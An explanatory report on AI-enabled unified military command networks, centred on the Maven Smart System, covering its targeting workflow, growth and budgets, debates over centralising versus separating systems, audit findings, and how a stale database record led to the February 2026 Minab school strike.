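# Unified military command networks with AI: the risks of one system that recommends decisions from the front line to strategic command

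## What a unified command network is and why armed forces are building one

A unified command network connects an armed force's sensors, databases, communications and weapons through common software, so that people in different units and headquarters can work from the same information. It supports command and control (C2), the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders direct forces. Computers have helped with parts of C2 since the early Cold War. The newer element is an AI-based recommendation layer, which is software that runs on top of the connected systems and proposes or ranks actions for people to approve. It may suggest that an object in a satellite picture is a missile launcher, or that one aircraft is better placed than another to attack it.

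The largest known case is the Maven Smart System (MSS), the US military's main AI-enabled command software, which the data company Palantir builds. In September 2026, a Pentagon official said it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The Pentagon wants to use MSS for much of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the US effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across services and allies.

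Such a network can reach all three levels of command: tactical (units in contact with an enemy), operational (a campaign or a region) and strategic (national leadership and nuclear forces). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command already uses MSS. That includes Strategic Command, which is in charge of the nuclear forces. How Strategic Command uses MSS is not public. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that the command referred questions about MSS to the Pentagon, which declined to comment.

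### One detection, from sensor to assessment

In this example, the US Army has parked an old truck on a training range as a practice target. The truck is invented, but the description of the command system's functions comes mostly from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The explainer draws on public demonstrations, press reports and unpublished Palantir documents.

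A drone films the truck. The footage comes with a time, a position and the drone's identity. These are the first entries in the footage's provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from, when, and what anyone did to it afterwards.

The film is one of many data sources. In 2024, US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used 179 sources in its deployment of MSS, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as cited by CSIS. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. The same interface combines the pictures with documents and with records of where friendly forces and civilians are. When two records of a place conflict, one must count as official, and the database that holds it is the authoritative database. An official entry can still be out of date, as a preliminary US assessment of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab,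 Iran, found.

Next, the film is scanned by a recognition model, which is software that has learned from labelled images to find and name objects. It draws a yellow box around the truck to mark a detection, meaning that the software has classified something there as a certain type of object. An analyst can confirm or reject the label.

A radar may also have reported an object at that spot. Sensor fusion combines reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is where, and the system keeps a track, which is a running record of the object's identity and position. Officials use "fuse" more loosely than engineers do. Often they mean only that MSS shows many feeds on one map, where one truck can still appear as two symbols.

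The user moves the detection into a workflow with a few clicks. A recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or guns within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. This produces courses of action (COAs), which are proposed plans for which forces do what and when, and a person picks one. In the version that the Army developed, the software then sends the request through the chain of command for approval, and the order goes digitally to the firing unit. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax.

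Afterwards a sensor scans the range again, and analysts file a damage assessment in the same system. That assessment can then be used as input for the first step. Klare writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that the software used in the war could review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes.

People act at several points along this chain, but each step relies on the output of the one before. The ranking algorithm uses the recorded identity and position of the truck. If the label is wrong, the algorithm will rank sensible options against the wrong object, and an officer who reads only the ranked list has little chance of noticing. Someone has to go back to the film to catch the mistake. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should cast doubt on it, makes this check less likely.

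### Four things that "one system" can mean

Pentagon budget documents describe putting command software onto "a single pane of glass", but the office that runs MSS has described CJADC2 as "not a single system" but a series of connected capabilities. Both can be true, because "one system" can mean at least four arrangements, and an armed force can buy some of them without the rest. For example, a corps headquarters and a regional command might both be interested in the truck.

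When two headquarters share data, they read the same records, though each may use its own software to do so. The *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* from the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, describes the War Data Platform as the department's "data integration layer" and lists MSS separately as the decision-making system. A wrong record reaches both headquarters, but each can still interpret it in its own way.

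On a shared screen, both look at the same live map, but they need not see everything on it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army developed MSS, reports that the software can restrict data and change the display according to a user's role or clearance, which helped NATO members take part in a US exercise in 2023.

Two headquarters that share a screen may also share a model, meaning that the same recognition software or language model serves both. A common screen does not require a shared model, and the developers of MSS have at various times had several companies supplying computer-vision algorithms for the same task. Where every headquarters depends on one model, a second headquarters is a weaker check than it appears, because whatever the model mislabels for the corps it will probably mislabel for the regional command too. Engineers call this a common-cause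 failure, in which one event disables several parts meant to back each other up.

Sharing recommendations unifies command the most, because both headquarters receive proposals from the same ranking software and begin deliberating from the same shortlist. Commanders who share only a picture of the situation may still disagree about what to do. A former senior defence official made a similar distinction in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), calling a platform for awareness and information-sharing and a platform for command and control "two fundamentally different things". The official did not yet know which one the Pentagon intended MSS to become.

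MSS has elements of all four, to differing degrees. The evidence for joining systems is mostly about data and screens, and does not necessarily apply to a common model or ranking.

### How MSS grew

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place shortly afterwards. "Maven" is the wider programme, which includes the recognition models, and the Maven Smart System (MSS) is the software platform that uses them.

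Much of the platform took shape in the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice. In 2020 the corps started an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon, which began as a tabletop exercise in the basement of its headquarters, according to the Department of War. MeriTalk reported that John Cogbill, a general in the corps, told a conference in 2024 that the original idea was to take in data, run AI on it to find possible targets and pass those digitally to a shooter. The exercises grew to include live fire at practice targets. Soldiers and developers revised the software in 90-day cycles, with at least 21 companies taking part. Probasco's interviewees also described a mild case of brittleness, which is when a model performs well in the conditions it was trained or tested for but much worse outside them. An algorithm got worse when the weather shifted, and the developers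 adjusted it. At other times operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop.

Around 2022 the Pentagon split responsibility between two bodies. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery, took over the recognition models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for MSS licences and managed the text functions. A contract of May 2024, worth up to $480 million, was initially to cover five combatant commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion.

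Palantir's documents list six basic functions:

- battlespace management
- target management
- planning and execution
- computer-vision detections
- help with deciding what may go to foreign partners
- generative AI

The list already leaves out some uses. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, described Maven's spread into logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgeting data. He said the Iran war had shown that planners needed a 90-day view of their munitions. A mistake in these functions might be a stock figure that makes a plan seem feasible when the missiles for it do not exist, which is a very different error from mislabelling a truck.

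Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, gave figures of about 50,000 for January 2026 and over 100,000 for September, and linked the latest doubling to the war. These figures are a poor guide to how many people rely on the recommendations. The Marine Corps, for example, has replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application, so Marines who file these reports count as users too. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Corps opened MSS to all its commands, including reserves, on any network they may use. Its previous licence had covered only certain commands, on one secret network.

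In a memo on 9 March 2026, the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that MSS become a programme of record by the end of September. A programme of record is a formally approved acquisition programme with its own line in the defence budget. Feinberg also moved oversight from the NGA to the CDAO and called AI-enabled decision-making the "cornerstone" of the CJADC2 strategy. Tens of thousands of people were using MSS by then, but Emelia Probasco told DefenseScoop that it had lacked formal training because the armed services only start work on training and maintenance once they see a programme of record.

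It is unclear whether the status took effect on time. In August a Pentagon official said only that the department was continuing "to evaluate programmatic options" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, Harper's report still described the change as something Feinberg had directed. Neither Terrill's account of the Marine Corps licence in October nor ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, on the renaming of the CDAO in November, mentions a completed transition. Palantir announced in 2024 that Maven had become a programme of record at the NGA in 2023, so a claim that "Maven is a programme of record" may refer to that earlier arrangement.

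The budget line that pays for MSS licences, engineering and cloud computing was about $103 million in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for more than $2 billion, of which over $1.5 billion would widen access to MSS, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). It plans to ask for more than $1.9 billion in each of the following four years. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* gives a figure of $2.3 billion, which counts MSS together with the Joint Fires Network, a companion battle-management platform.

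In the same documents, officials justify the increase as a move away from "fragmented deployments". The unified network is therefore still partly a plan, and in August the Pentagon did not answer directly when DefenseScoop asked whether all the commands could access the latest technology through MSS. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, had found that the Pentagon lacked a framework to guide CJADC2 and had yet to specify goals or track progress towards them. The ownership of MSS is also unclear. Terrill calls it a government-owned platform, whereas Stanley introduced it in March as Palantir's software-as-a-service product, and the budget pays for licences. Anyone who had to run or inspect MSS without Palantir would need to know exactly what the government owns.

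### What the language models do

A large language model is a program that has learned from huge quantities of text and produces text in reply to a request. MSS uses these models alongside recognition models, which deal with images. Palantir's documents describe one tool that lets users ask questions about documents they have uploaded, and another that gives assistants access to an organisation's own information. A third lets people build and release language-model functions without writing code. This matters for testing because new functions can then come from a headquarters as well as from the developer.

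Other uses influence decisions more directly. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections, and that they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. According to Klare, commanders can have the combined system list targets by type, such as radar stations or communications nodes, and rank them by strategic importance. Strategic importance cannot be measured as distance or time to strike can, so the system's ranking is a judgement.

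MSS also uses a language model in a library of rules on disclosure to foreign partners, because disclosure is a slow process that delays the sharing of intelligence. The Pentagon wants AI to do more than answer questions, and its Agent Network project aims to embed AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) in command systems such as MSS, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The language model has been Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon moved to replace in 2026 after a dispute over the terms of use.

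It is hard to tell from outside how well any of this works. Palantir's best-known demonstration, from 2023, used a notional scenario and showed functions that were not yet available. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but CSIS repeats the claim without a baseline or an error rate. Officials also say the military uses MSS to process about 6 million pages of text a day, but nobody has published how often the resulting summaries are right.

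### The case for joining the systems

The argument for using AI begins with a shortage of analysts. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US had more cameras in the air than analysts to review their footage, and nobody reviewed what some drones collected around the clock. Satellites widen the gap. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial imagery company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day's pictures from Maxar's satellites. Realistically, most of this material will go unseen unless software screens it first. A recognition model that makes mistakes can therefore be a large improvement, provided that people treat a lack of detections as weak evidence that nothing is there.

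Another reason to join systems together is to avoid copying data between them by hand. Stanley said in March 2026 that before MSS, targeting ran through "eight or nine systems" ("six, eight, ten", he told another audience), and people moved detections from one to the next manually. Some analysts worked with printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, estimates from memory that his people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it, though the figures are probably rounded. Copying by hand wasted time and was also a safety risk, because people could mistype a coordinate or pass on an old version. Probasco found many openings for error in the manual process. An officer who has to check a separate terminal to find out where civilians or friendly troops are may not do so in time,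 while a joined map can show them beside the target.

The software also gives the Army staffs that coordinate artillery easy access to satellite images, which they lacked without it. Commanders who once waited hours for a new picture now receive one within minutes, with detections already marked. They can use the time saved to think or to handle more targets. Nearly all the public figures from the Iran war are counts of targets.

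The most quoted figure in favour of MSS comes from Scarlet Dragon, where roughly 20 people in the corps used the software to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. That cell is widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history.

The comparison comes from Probasco's study, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in August 2024. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one development exercise. They studied how the Army got the software built and state that its application was not their focus. The sentence with the comparison has no endnote. It does not define "performance", which could mean targets per day, minutes per target or something else, and it gives no error rate for either cell. CSIS quotes the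 comparison as the most striking public measure of the productivity gain, and Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* repeats it, but neither adds independent evidence.

The two figures may also count staff differently. Palantir's engineers worked alongside the soldiers during the exercises, and other people elsewhere built and maintained the models. If the 2,000 include supporting staff and the 20 do not, the ratio of a hundred to one overstates the saving. The cell of 2,000 also fought a war, while the cell of 20 shot at practice targets on a range. In the two decades between them, communications and sensors improved independently of MSS. The software very likely saved some labour, and a saving well short of a hundredfold would still be worth having. But the comparison does not show that 20 people with MSS choose targets as accurately as 2,000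 did without it.

A second number has similarly shifted, from counting decisions to counting recommendations. Probasco wrote in 2024 that Army leaders hoped to make one thousand high-quality decisions an hour about choosing and dismissing targets. By March 2026, Tom's Hardware reports, the director of the NGA was saying that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Generating a recommendation is easier than making a good decision about it. CSIS says that MSS can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", and infers this from users' ability to validate the AI's labels in the interface. Testing whether quality held up would require comparing decisions made with and without the software against what was actually on the ground.

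### Other armed forces

NATO bought a version of MSS in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. The purchase gives the allies a common platform with the United States. It also means that both rely on Palantir's software, so a fault in a shared component could affect both at once.

Ukraine's Delta system grew out of the work of a volunteer group, Aerorozvidka. It puts reports from drones, satellites, sensors and people on a shared digital map. Automatic recognition of vehicles in drone video came after the map. The government approved Delta's use across the defence forces in February 2023, a year into the full-scale Russian invasion.

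The UK's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a Digital Targeting Web by 2027 to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the services. The Ministry of Defence announced more than £1 billion for it. On paper, the plan allows several suppliers and several models to share common connections.

Public knowledge of the Israeli systems comes largely from journalists. Citing intelligence officers, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call described the Gospel, which recommends buildings as targets, in November 2023 and Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants, in April 2024. The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. These accounts concern tools for producing targets and do not show a single network that runs from the front line to the national leadership.

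The best public evidence for China comes from procurement requests. A CSET study reviewed thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024 for AI in command, communications, surveillance and targeting, and found that the PLA wanted decision-support systems, among other things. These requests are good evidence of the PLA's priorities, but much weaker evidence of what Chinese units have received, and they don't show whether the systems work.

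## Deciding which systems to join and which to keep apart

An armed force with ten systems that need to exchange information has three broad options. It can move the systems' work onto one platform, keep the systems and have them exchange data in a common format, or leave them separate and have people carry information between them. Real networks mix the three, so the force has to decide separately for each connection, because a weather feed does not need the same treatment as a link that sends orders to guns.

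### The three designs

On a single platform, everyone works in the same software, and older systems either close down or supply it with data. MSS, which has replaced several older systems, is the closest example. The main benefit is that planners can see how one decision affects another. *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how planners at US Central Command used to collect information from operations staff, then from logistics staff, and combine the two in documents and slides. After the CDAO joined two large data systems, planners could see a supply problem and change the plan while they were still drafting a course of action. The risks are that everything on the platform can fail together and that leaving the supplier may be very expensive for the buyer.

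Under common standards, each system keeps its own software and owner but shares its data through an application programming interface (API), a defined access point for other programs. The Army is trying something like this in Next Generation Command and Control, its new battlefield network. According to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), the 4th Infantry Division is receiving software from Anduril and the 25th Infantry Division from Lockheed Martin. Officials want every unit to have access to the same data, whichever product it uses. If one product performs poorly, the Army can turn to the other.

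The weak point is that two systems can use the same format but define the data in it differently. Both may send a field called "status" that means the gun works in one system and that its crew is on duty in the other. Testing is also harder, because if each of ten systems is in use in two versions, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and nobody will test them all.

In the third design, which GAO calls the "swivel chair", an analyst reads from several displays and types the results into another system. This causes delays and copying errors, and a useful fact can stay in a tool that isn't connected to the others, a problem that the Minab strike raised. But a fault in one system cannot spread to the next by itself, and the analyst may notice an absurd entry. How often that happens depends on the workload, and someone who copies fifty coordinates an hour probably doesn't check many of them.

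### Counting the connections

If each of the ten systems exchanges data directly with every other, they need 45 links. In general, n systems need n(n−1)/2. Connecting them all to a central hub takes ten links. An eleventh system would add ten links to the first arrangement and one to the second. GAO writes that full command and control in a contested environment requires linking hundreds of critical systems. Two hundred systems would need 19,900 direct links, or 200 through a hub.

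Every exchange then depends on the hub. Suppose, using invented figures, that the hub and each link work 99 per cent of the time and fail independently. Two systems with a direct link can reach each other 99 per cent of the time. Through the hub they need two links and the hub itself, so the figure falls slightly, to 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97 per cent. A hub failure also cuts off all 45 pairs of systems at once, whereas the failure of a direct link cuts off only one pair. At 99 per cent, the hub would be down for a total of more than three and a half days a year.

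An error in a shared hub reaches more users than an error in a direct link between two systems. When a direct link garbles a grid reference, only those two systems are affected, and a third may still hold the correct position. A hub with the same fault shows every user the same wrong position, and their agreement looks like confirmation. However, engineers have to correct a fault in the hub only once.

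A common data standard reduces the number of translators needed without routing data through a central hub. Ten systems need only ten translators, one each to convert data into the shared format, and any two systems can then exchange data directly. They will usually still share a few services, such as the login service and the directory that lists where to find data, and these can become a hub even if nobody planned one.

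The formula overstates the work because few networks need a link between every pair of systems. A payroll system, for example, doesn't need radar data. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, a planned network of sensors, communications and command software. Its report, *Advanced Battle Management System* (2022), describes existing machine-to-machine sharing as mostly point-to-point, with feeds chosen in advance for missions that planners expect. This works until an unexpected mission comes up. The committee recommended a modular design with open standards, and warned that the design's success would depend on rigorous adherence to those standards.

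### Accidents that nobody designed

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known reason for caution in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small faults combined in a way the operators could not understand at the time. Perrow argued that such accidents come from two properties of a system.

Perrow traced some accidents to a combination of two properties in a system. The first is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other along paths that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see, often because one component serves several purposes. The second is tight coupling, which means that a disturbance in one part reaches the next quickly and leaves little time to stop and think. Perrow thought that either property was manageable alone. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people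 have time to sort out a muddle. A dam is tightly coupled, but people can foresee most of the ways it might fail. Where both properties are present, he called some accidents "normal", meaning that they follow from the structure of the system, not that they are frequent.

Perrow doubted that extra safety devices would solve the problem, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. He also thought an organisation could not fully meet the demands of a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses.

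In an invented case on the training range, a maintenance office marks an artillery battery as "unavailable" while technicians update its radios. The map of friendly forces uses the same field to decide which units to display, so the battery disappears from the map. The ranking software treats that empty part of the map as empty ground and stops warning that friendly troops are near the old truck. Each program does what its designers specified, so testing any one of them alone would not find the fault. Somebody will probably ask where the battery went if the staff have an hour before anyone fires, but they may not if they have only a minute.

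### The reply from high-reliability research

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, began to study organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than expected given their technology. They observed US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company. On the carriers, they found that crews trained constantly, checked each other's work and reported their own mistakes without fear of punishment. At busy moments, whoever knew most made the decisions, whatever their rank, and even the most junior sailor on the deck could halt flight operations. The researchers concluded that good organisation can keep a dangerous technology safe for long periods.

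Both bodies of work have weaknesses as evidence. Perrow gave no accident rate, so a long period without accidents does not refute him. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records and could not rule out that others with the same habits had failed. Nancy Leveson and colleagues argued in 2009 that air traffic control is a poor counterexample to Perrow, because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by keeping aircraft far apart.

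Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear forces, which is probably the closest precedent for a unified command network. In one of his cases, the Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland as a backup, so that the crew could report whether the base still existed if its communications went dead. In January 1968 one of these bombers, with nuclear weapons on board, crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. If it had hit the base, commanders could have lost both the radar and the means of checking on it, and might have taken the silence for an attack. Sagan judged that the near misses fitted Perrow's theory better, though the fact that no accidental nuclear war took place is fair evidence for the other theory.

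A command network has complex interactions because the same records feed the map, the ranking of weapons and the supply plan, and damage reports from one strike shape the next list of targets. Its builders can still partly control how tightly the parts are coupled. Joining data adds complexity, but it tightens the coupling only if the builders also remove the pauses between steps. For example, a headquarters can have a live shared map and still require a person to release each request to a firing unit.

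The habits of a carrier crew are hard to reproduce in such a network. Everyone on deck can see within seconds whether an aircraft has landed safely, but an analyst may never learn whether a label was right. A crew trains together on one ship, while MSS has users in many organisations and its software keeps changing. The 18th Airborne Corps, whose soldiers revised the software alongside its developers, came closer to the Berkeley description. But corps officials told GAO that the lack of documented guidelines makes it hard for other units to copy the approach. High-reliability research seems a better guide to what one good unit can do than to how the whole network will behave.

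### What the auditors found

For their report on CJADC2, GAO's auditors read classified and unclassified plans and interviewed officials from the Joint Staff, the services and all 11 combatant commands between December 2022 and April 2025. The Pentagon had produced seven kinds of guiding document since 2020, including a strategy and a list of 12 functions that the connected systems should perform, but GAO found no framework among them for guiding spending or tracking progress. Officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their own projects contributed to CJADC2, and some said the documents had not changed how they thought about command and control.

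Meanwhile, the report lists data-sharing projects under way at eight combatant commands, in addition to the large programmes of the Army, Navy and Air Force. GAO warned that commands might solve problems that others had already solved, because those who ran experiments did not share their lessons widely. It did not estimate how much work was duplicated.

The effort's original slogan was to connect "every sensor" to "every shooter". A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard this as unrealistic and unhelpful. CDAO officials also said there would be no single data repository or integration layer across the department. The 2027 budget nevertheless describes the War Data Platform as an integration layer, which reflects a change in either the design or the terminology.

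Some of the barriers GAO found are legal and have little to do with software. One secret database is critical to cooperation between the US, Britain and Australia, but its marking bars all foreigners from seeing it. Once an official has applied such a marking, others find it hard to change, even when it is too strict. Agreements between allies also limit sharing. If the US shares data with both Australia and Japan, but those two have not agreed to share with each other, they cannot use the same data-sharing network. GAO treats restrictive classification as a hindrance, and for allied operations it plainly is one. But it also protects sources and limits what an intruder can reach, so somebody has to review the restrictions case by case.

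GAO recommended a framework with measures of progress, a way to share lessons, and a plan for the obstacles that no office was addressing. The Pentagon agreed with the last two and partly with the framework, saying that an existing review process would do much of the framework's job once it matured. In late July 2026, GAO still listed all three recommendations as open. Officials also agreed with the remaining recommendations in the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025), but these will stay open until the Inspector General can verify that officials have acted on them.

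These audits are good evidence about management, but they did not test whether people make better decisions with joined systems. The National Academies committee had received no information on the performance of the Air Force's components, so it did not judge them.

### One authority or many

Critics of centralisation may object to central software or to central management, which are easy to confuse. One office can manage many separate systems, and five services can independently buy the same platform.

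*Big Centralization, Small Bets, and the Warfighting Implications of Middling Progress* (Sharp and Hacker, 2023), a brief for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, warns against further centralizing the management of JADC2. This was the Pentagon's name for the effort before it added allies and renamed it CJADC2. Sharp and Hacker accept the controls that existed in 2023, but argue that a single office with power over every project would choose winners before the experiments had finished and would turn the losers into opponents. Todd Harrison, then at CSIS, had instead argued for a joint programme office, saying in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lack of JADC2 Coordination Across Services is ‘Recipe for Disaster,’ Analyst Warns* that without one the services will build networks that cannot work together.

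CSIS's *Pathways to Implementing Comprehensive and Collaborative JADC2*, which draws on almost 20 off-the-record discussions with officers, officials and contractors, recommends a middle course in which the services do much of the buying while a joint body oversees the overall architecture and checks that the products work together. This seems right, because the dangerous faults are likely to be in the connections between systems, for which no single service is responsible. An article carried by CNAS (2021) adds a practical reason: the services have spent so much on their existing systems that the Pentagon could hardly scrap them and start again.

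Sharp and Hacker expect only middling progress toward a joined network, with some units connected and others not, and they want every step to meet a "first, do no harm" test. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but GAO's August 2026 audit found no schedule showing which units will be equipped when, and no estimate of the full cost. The Army will therefore probably operate a partly joined network for at least six years, and someone should assess that network as a design in its own right.

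Soon after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Maggie Smith, an Army cyber officer, and Jason Atwell of the security company Mandiant argued against central software in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Officials had compared JADC2 to the ride-hailing service Uber, and Smith and Atwell asked what happens to Uber's users where there is no signal. They argued that each added device gives an intruder another way in, while someone who breaks into one of several separate systems does not gain access to the others. They were also concerned that distant headquarters may start to manage small units directly, and that commanders may defer to the software's plans over the advice of their own staff.

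Smith and Atwell reason from examples and have no test results. They also assume that everything runs through one shared cloud, but the Air Force design already included a local copy for units that lose their connection. Their point about headquarters does not depend on that assumption, because a commander with a live picture of every platoon can interfere whether or not the network has a local copy.

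### The case against leaving things as they are

Officials respond that keeping systems separate also has disadvantages. According to GAO, the Pentagon's modernisation strategy warns that staffs cannot use AI on isolated data, and that the US could fall significantly behind countries that can. In ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, Stanley says "we need to make better decisions faster with data". These arguments are about speed and competition, and do not compare how often the old and new arrangements fail.

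Keeping systems separate, with people in between, can also lead to accidents. In April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. Sharp and Hacker note that the fighters had newer radios, which were incompatible with those in the helicopters. Scott Snook's study of the case, *Friendly Fire* (2000), found that the radios were only part of the cause. Controllers in a command aircraft knew that helicopters were operating in the area, but over the years each unit had departed from the written procedures in its own way.

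CSIS observes that US forces have fought effectively since 2001 despite their fractured systems. Their enemies could not seriously attack their communications, so this record provides little evidence of how those systems would perform in a war with China, or of how a joined network would withstand such an attack.

The officials' argument is strongest for sharing information that can prevent deaths, such as the positions of friendly troops and civilians. It is much weaker for merging the software that ranks options, because units don't need a common ranking to avoid shooting at a friendly helicopter.

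### Deciding link by link

For the training range, one reasonable set of choices might be:

| Connection | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly positions to the targeting map | Automatic, with the age of each entry on display | A missing unit can cost lives, and an old position looks like a new one |
| Weather to the planning software | Common format | Several suppliers can provide it, and the Army can replace any of them |
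| Ammunition stocks to the planning software | Automatic, read-only | Planners need the figures but have no reason to change them |
| Ranked options to the firing unit | A person releases each request | The pause gives someone time to ask a question |
| Nuclear command systems to the range network | No connection | The corps gains little, and the link would open a new route into the nuclear forces |

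Some people would dispute the last row in a larger network. The National Academies committee wanted the Air Force system to serve nuclear command's data needs too.

### What the approving official should have in writing

Before a US military system goes live, an official has to grant it an authority to operate, a formal security approval. ExecutiveGov reports that this can take up to 18 months and that the Pentagon is looking for ways to speed it up. Access can also come before an implementation plan, as when the Marine Corps opened MSS to all its commands and said the plan would follow separately, according to Terrill. Whatever the timetable, an official should have written answers about three things before approving a connection.

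The first is the data. The document should name the office that owns each kind of record, define every shared field, and state who may correct an entry and how quickly the correction reaches the other systems. In the invented case of the missing battery, a one-line definition of "unavailable" would have exposed the problem before anyone connected the systems.

The second is the interfaces. GAO found that suppliers' proprietary APIs can restrict the government's ability to connect and update software. The official therefore needs to know whether the government may give the specification to a rival company, who approves changes to it, and who tests the systems on both sides after each update.

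The third is the right to disconnect. Someone on duty at each end should have the authority to cut the link without asking superiors, much as a junior sailor can halt flight operations. Disconnecting can hurt others, because the unit's positions disappear from everyone else's map. The agreement should therefore specify whom the unit must tell, how other screens will mark its last known data, which functions it can still use on its own, and who reconciles the two sets of records when it reconnects.

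## Checking the data that recommendations rest on

A record can be wrong even if there is a written agreement about who owns it. If the soldiers left a barracks years ago and nobody updated the record, the ranking software can still put the building at the top of its list.

### What a usable record needs

Suppose the range office tows away the old truck and turns the corner where it stood into a visitor car park. The truck's record can now mislead people in several ways, each with its own fix.

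A record can be only partly accurate, because it contains several claims, such as where an object is, what it is and who uses it. The coordinates are still exact, but the claim about the truck is false. An officer who compares the coordinates with a map will find that they match, and may take this as a check on the whole record.

A record also needs the date of the newest evidence behind it. Some systems store only the date of the last edit, so a claim from 2019 looks current if a clerk corrects a spelling today. It also looks current if a reviewer approves the record again after looking at a photograph from 2019. A building's position and its purpose may need separate dates.

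If an entry doesn't name its source, nobody can go back to the evidence or judge how good it was. "Range office" is a poor way to record the source if the office copied the position from an engineer's map, because a reader who later finds the same position on that map will think two sources agree.

Official status determines which entry people must use when two conflict, but it is not evidence that the entry is correct. A guard who walks past the car park every morning has better information about it than the authoritative database. If that information stays in the guard's logbook, the targeting map will show a truck even if the guard has recorded otherwise.

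Corrections need a route from the person who notices a change to the office that is allowed to edit the record, and from that office to everyone who holds a copy. Copy holders must be told because a planning file exported on Monday will not change when the office corrects the database on Tuesday.

### How a school stayed on a target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A preliminary US military investigation found that the missiles were American, according to The New York Times (2026).

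The school building was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), an elite branch of Iran's armed forces. The Times concluded from satellite images that a fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post analysis published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, dates the wall to 2015. The watchtowers disappeared, the school gained three public entrances, and someone painted a sports field on the asphalt. A Reuters investigation, published in The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school also had a website and had been visible online for years.

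The US targeting database still listed the building as a military site. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's military intelligence service, maintains this database. Each target has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for the Minab entry was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. One of the Post's sources said the building was listed as a factory, while Bloomberg's sources said it was listed as an IRGC naval facility.

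At least one analyst had noticed the change. Bloomberg reported in *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that the analyst entered remarks about the site in 2019 in a digital tool not connected to the targeting database, and that the remarks never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. The article also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials were using imagery that had not been updated in seven years.

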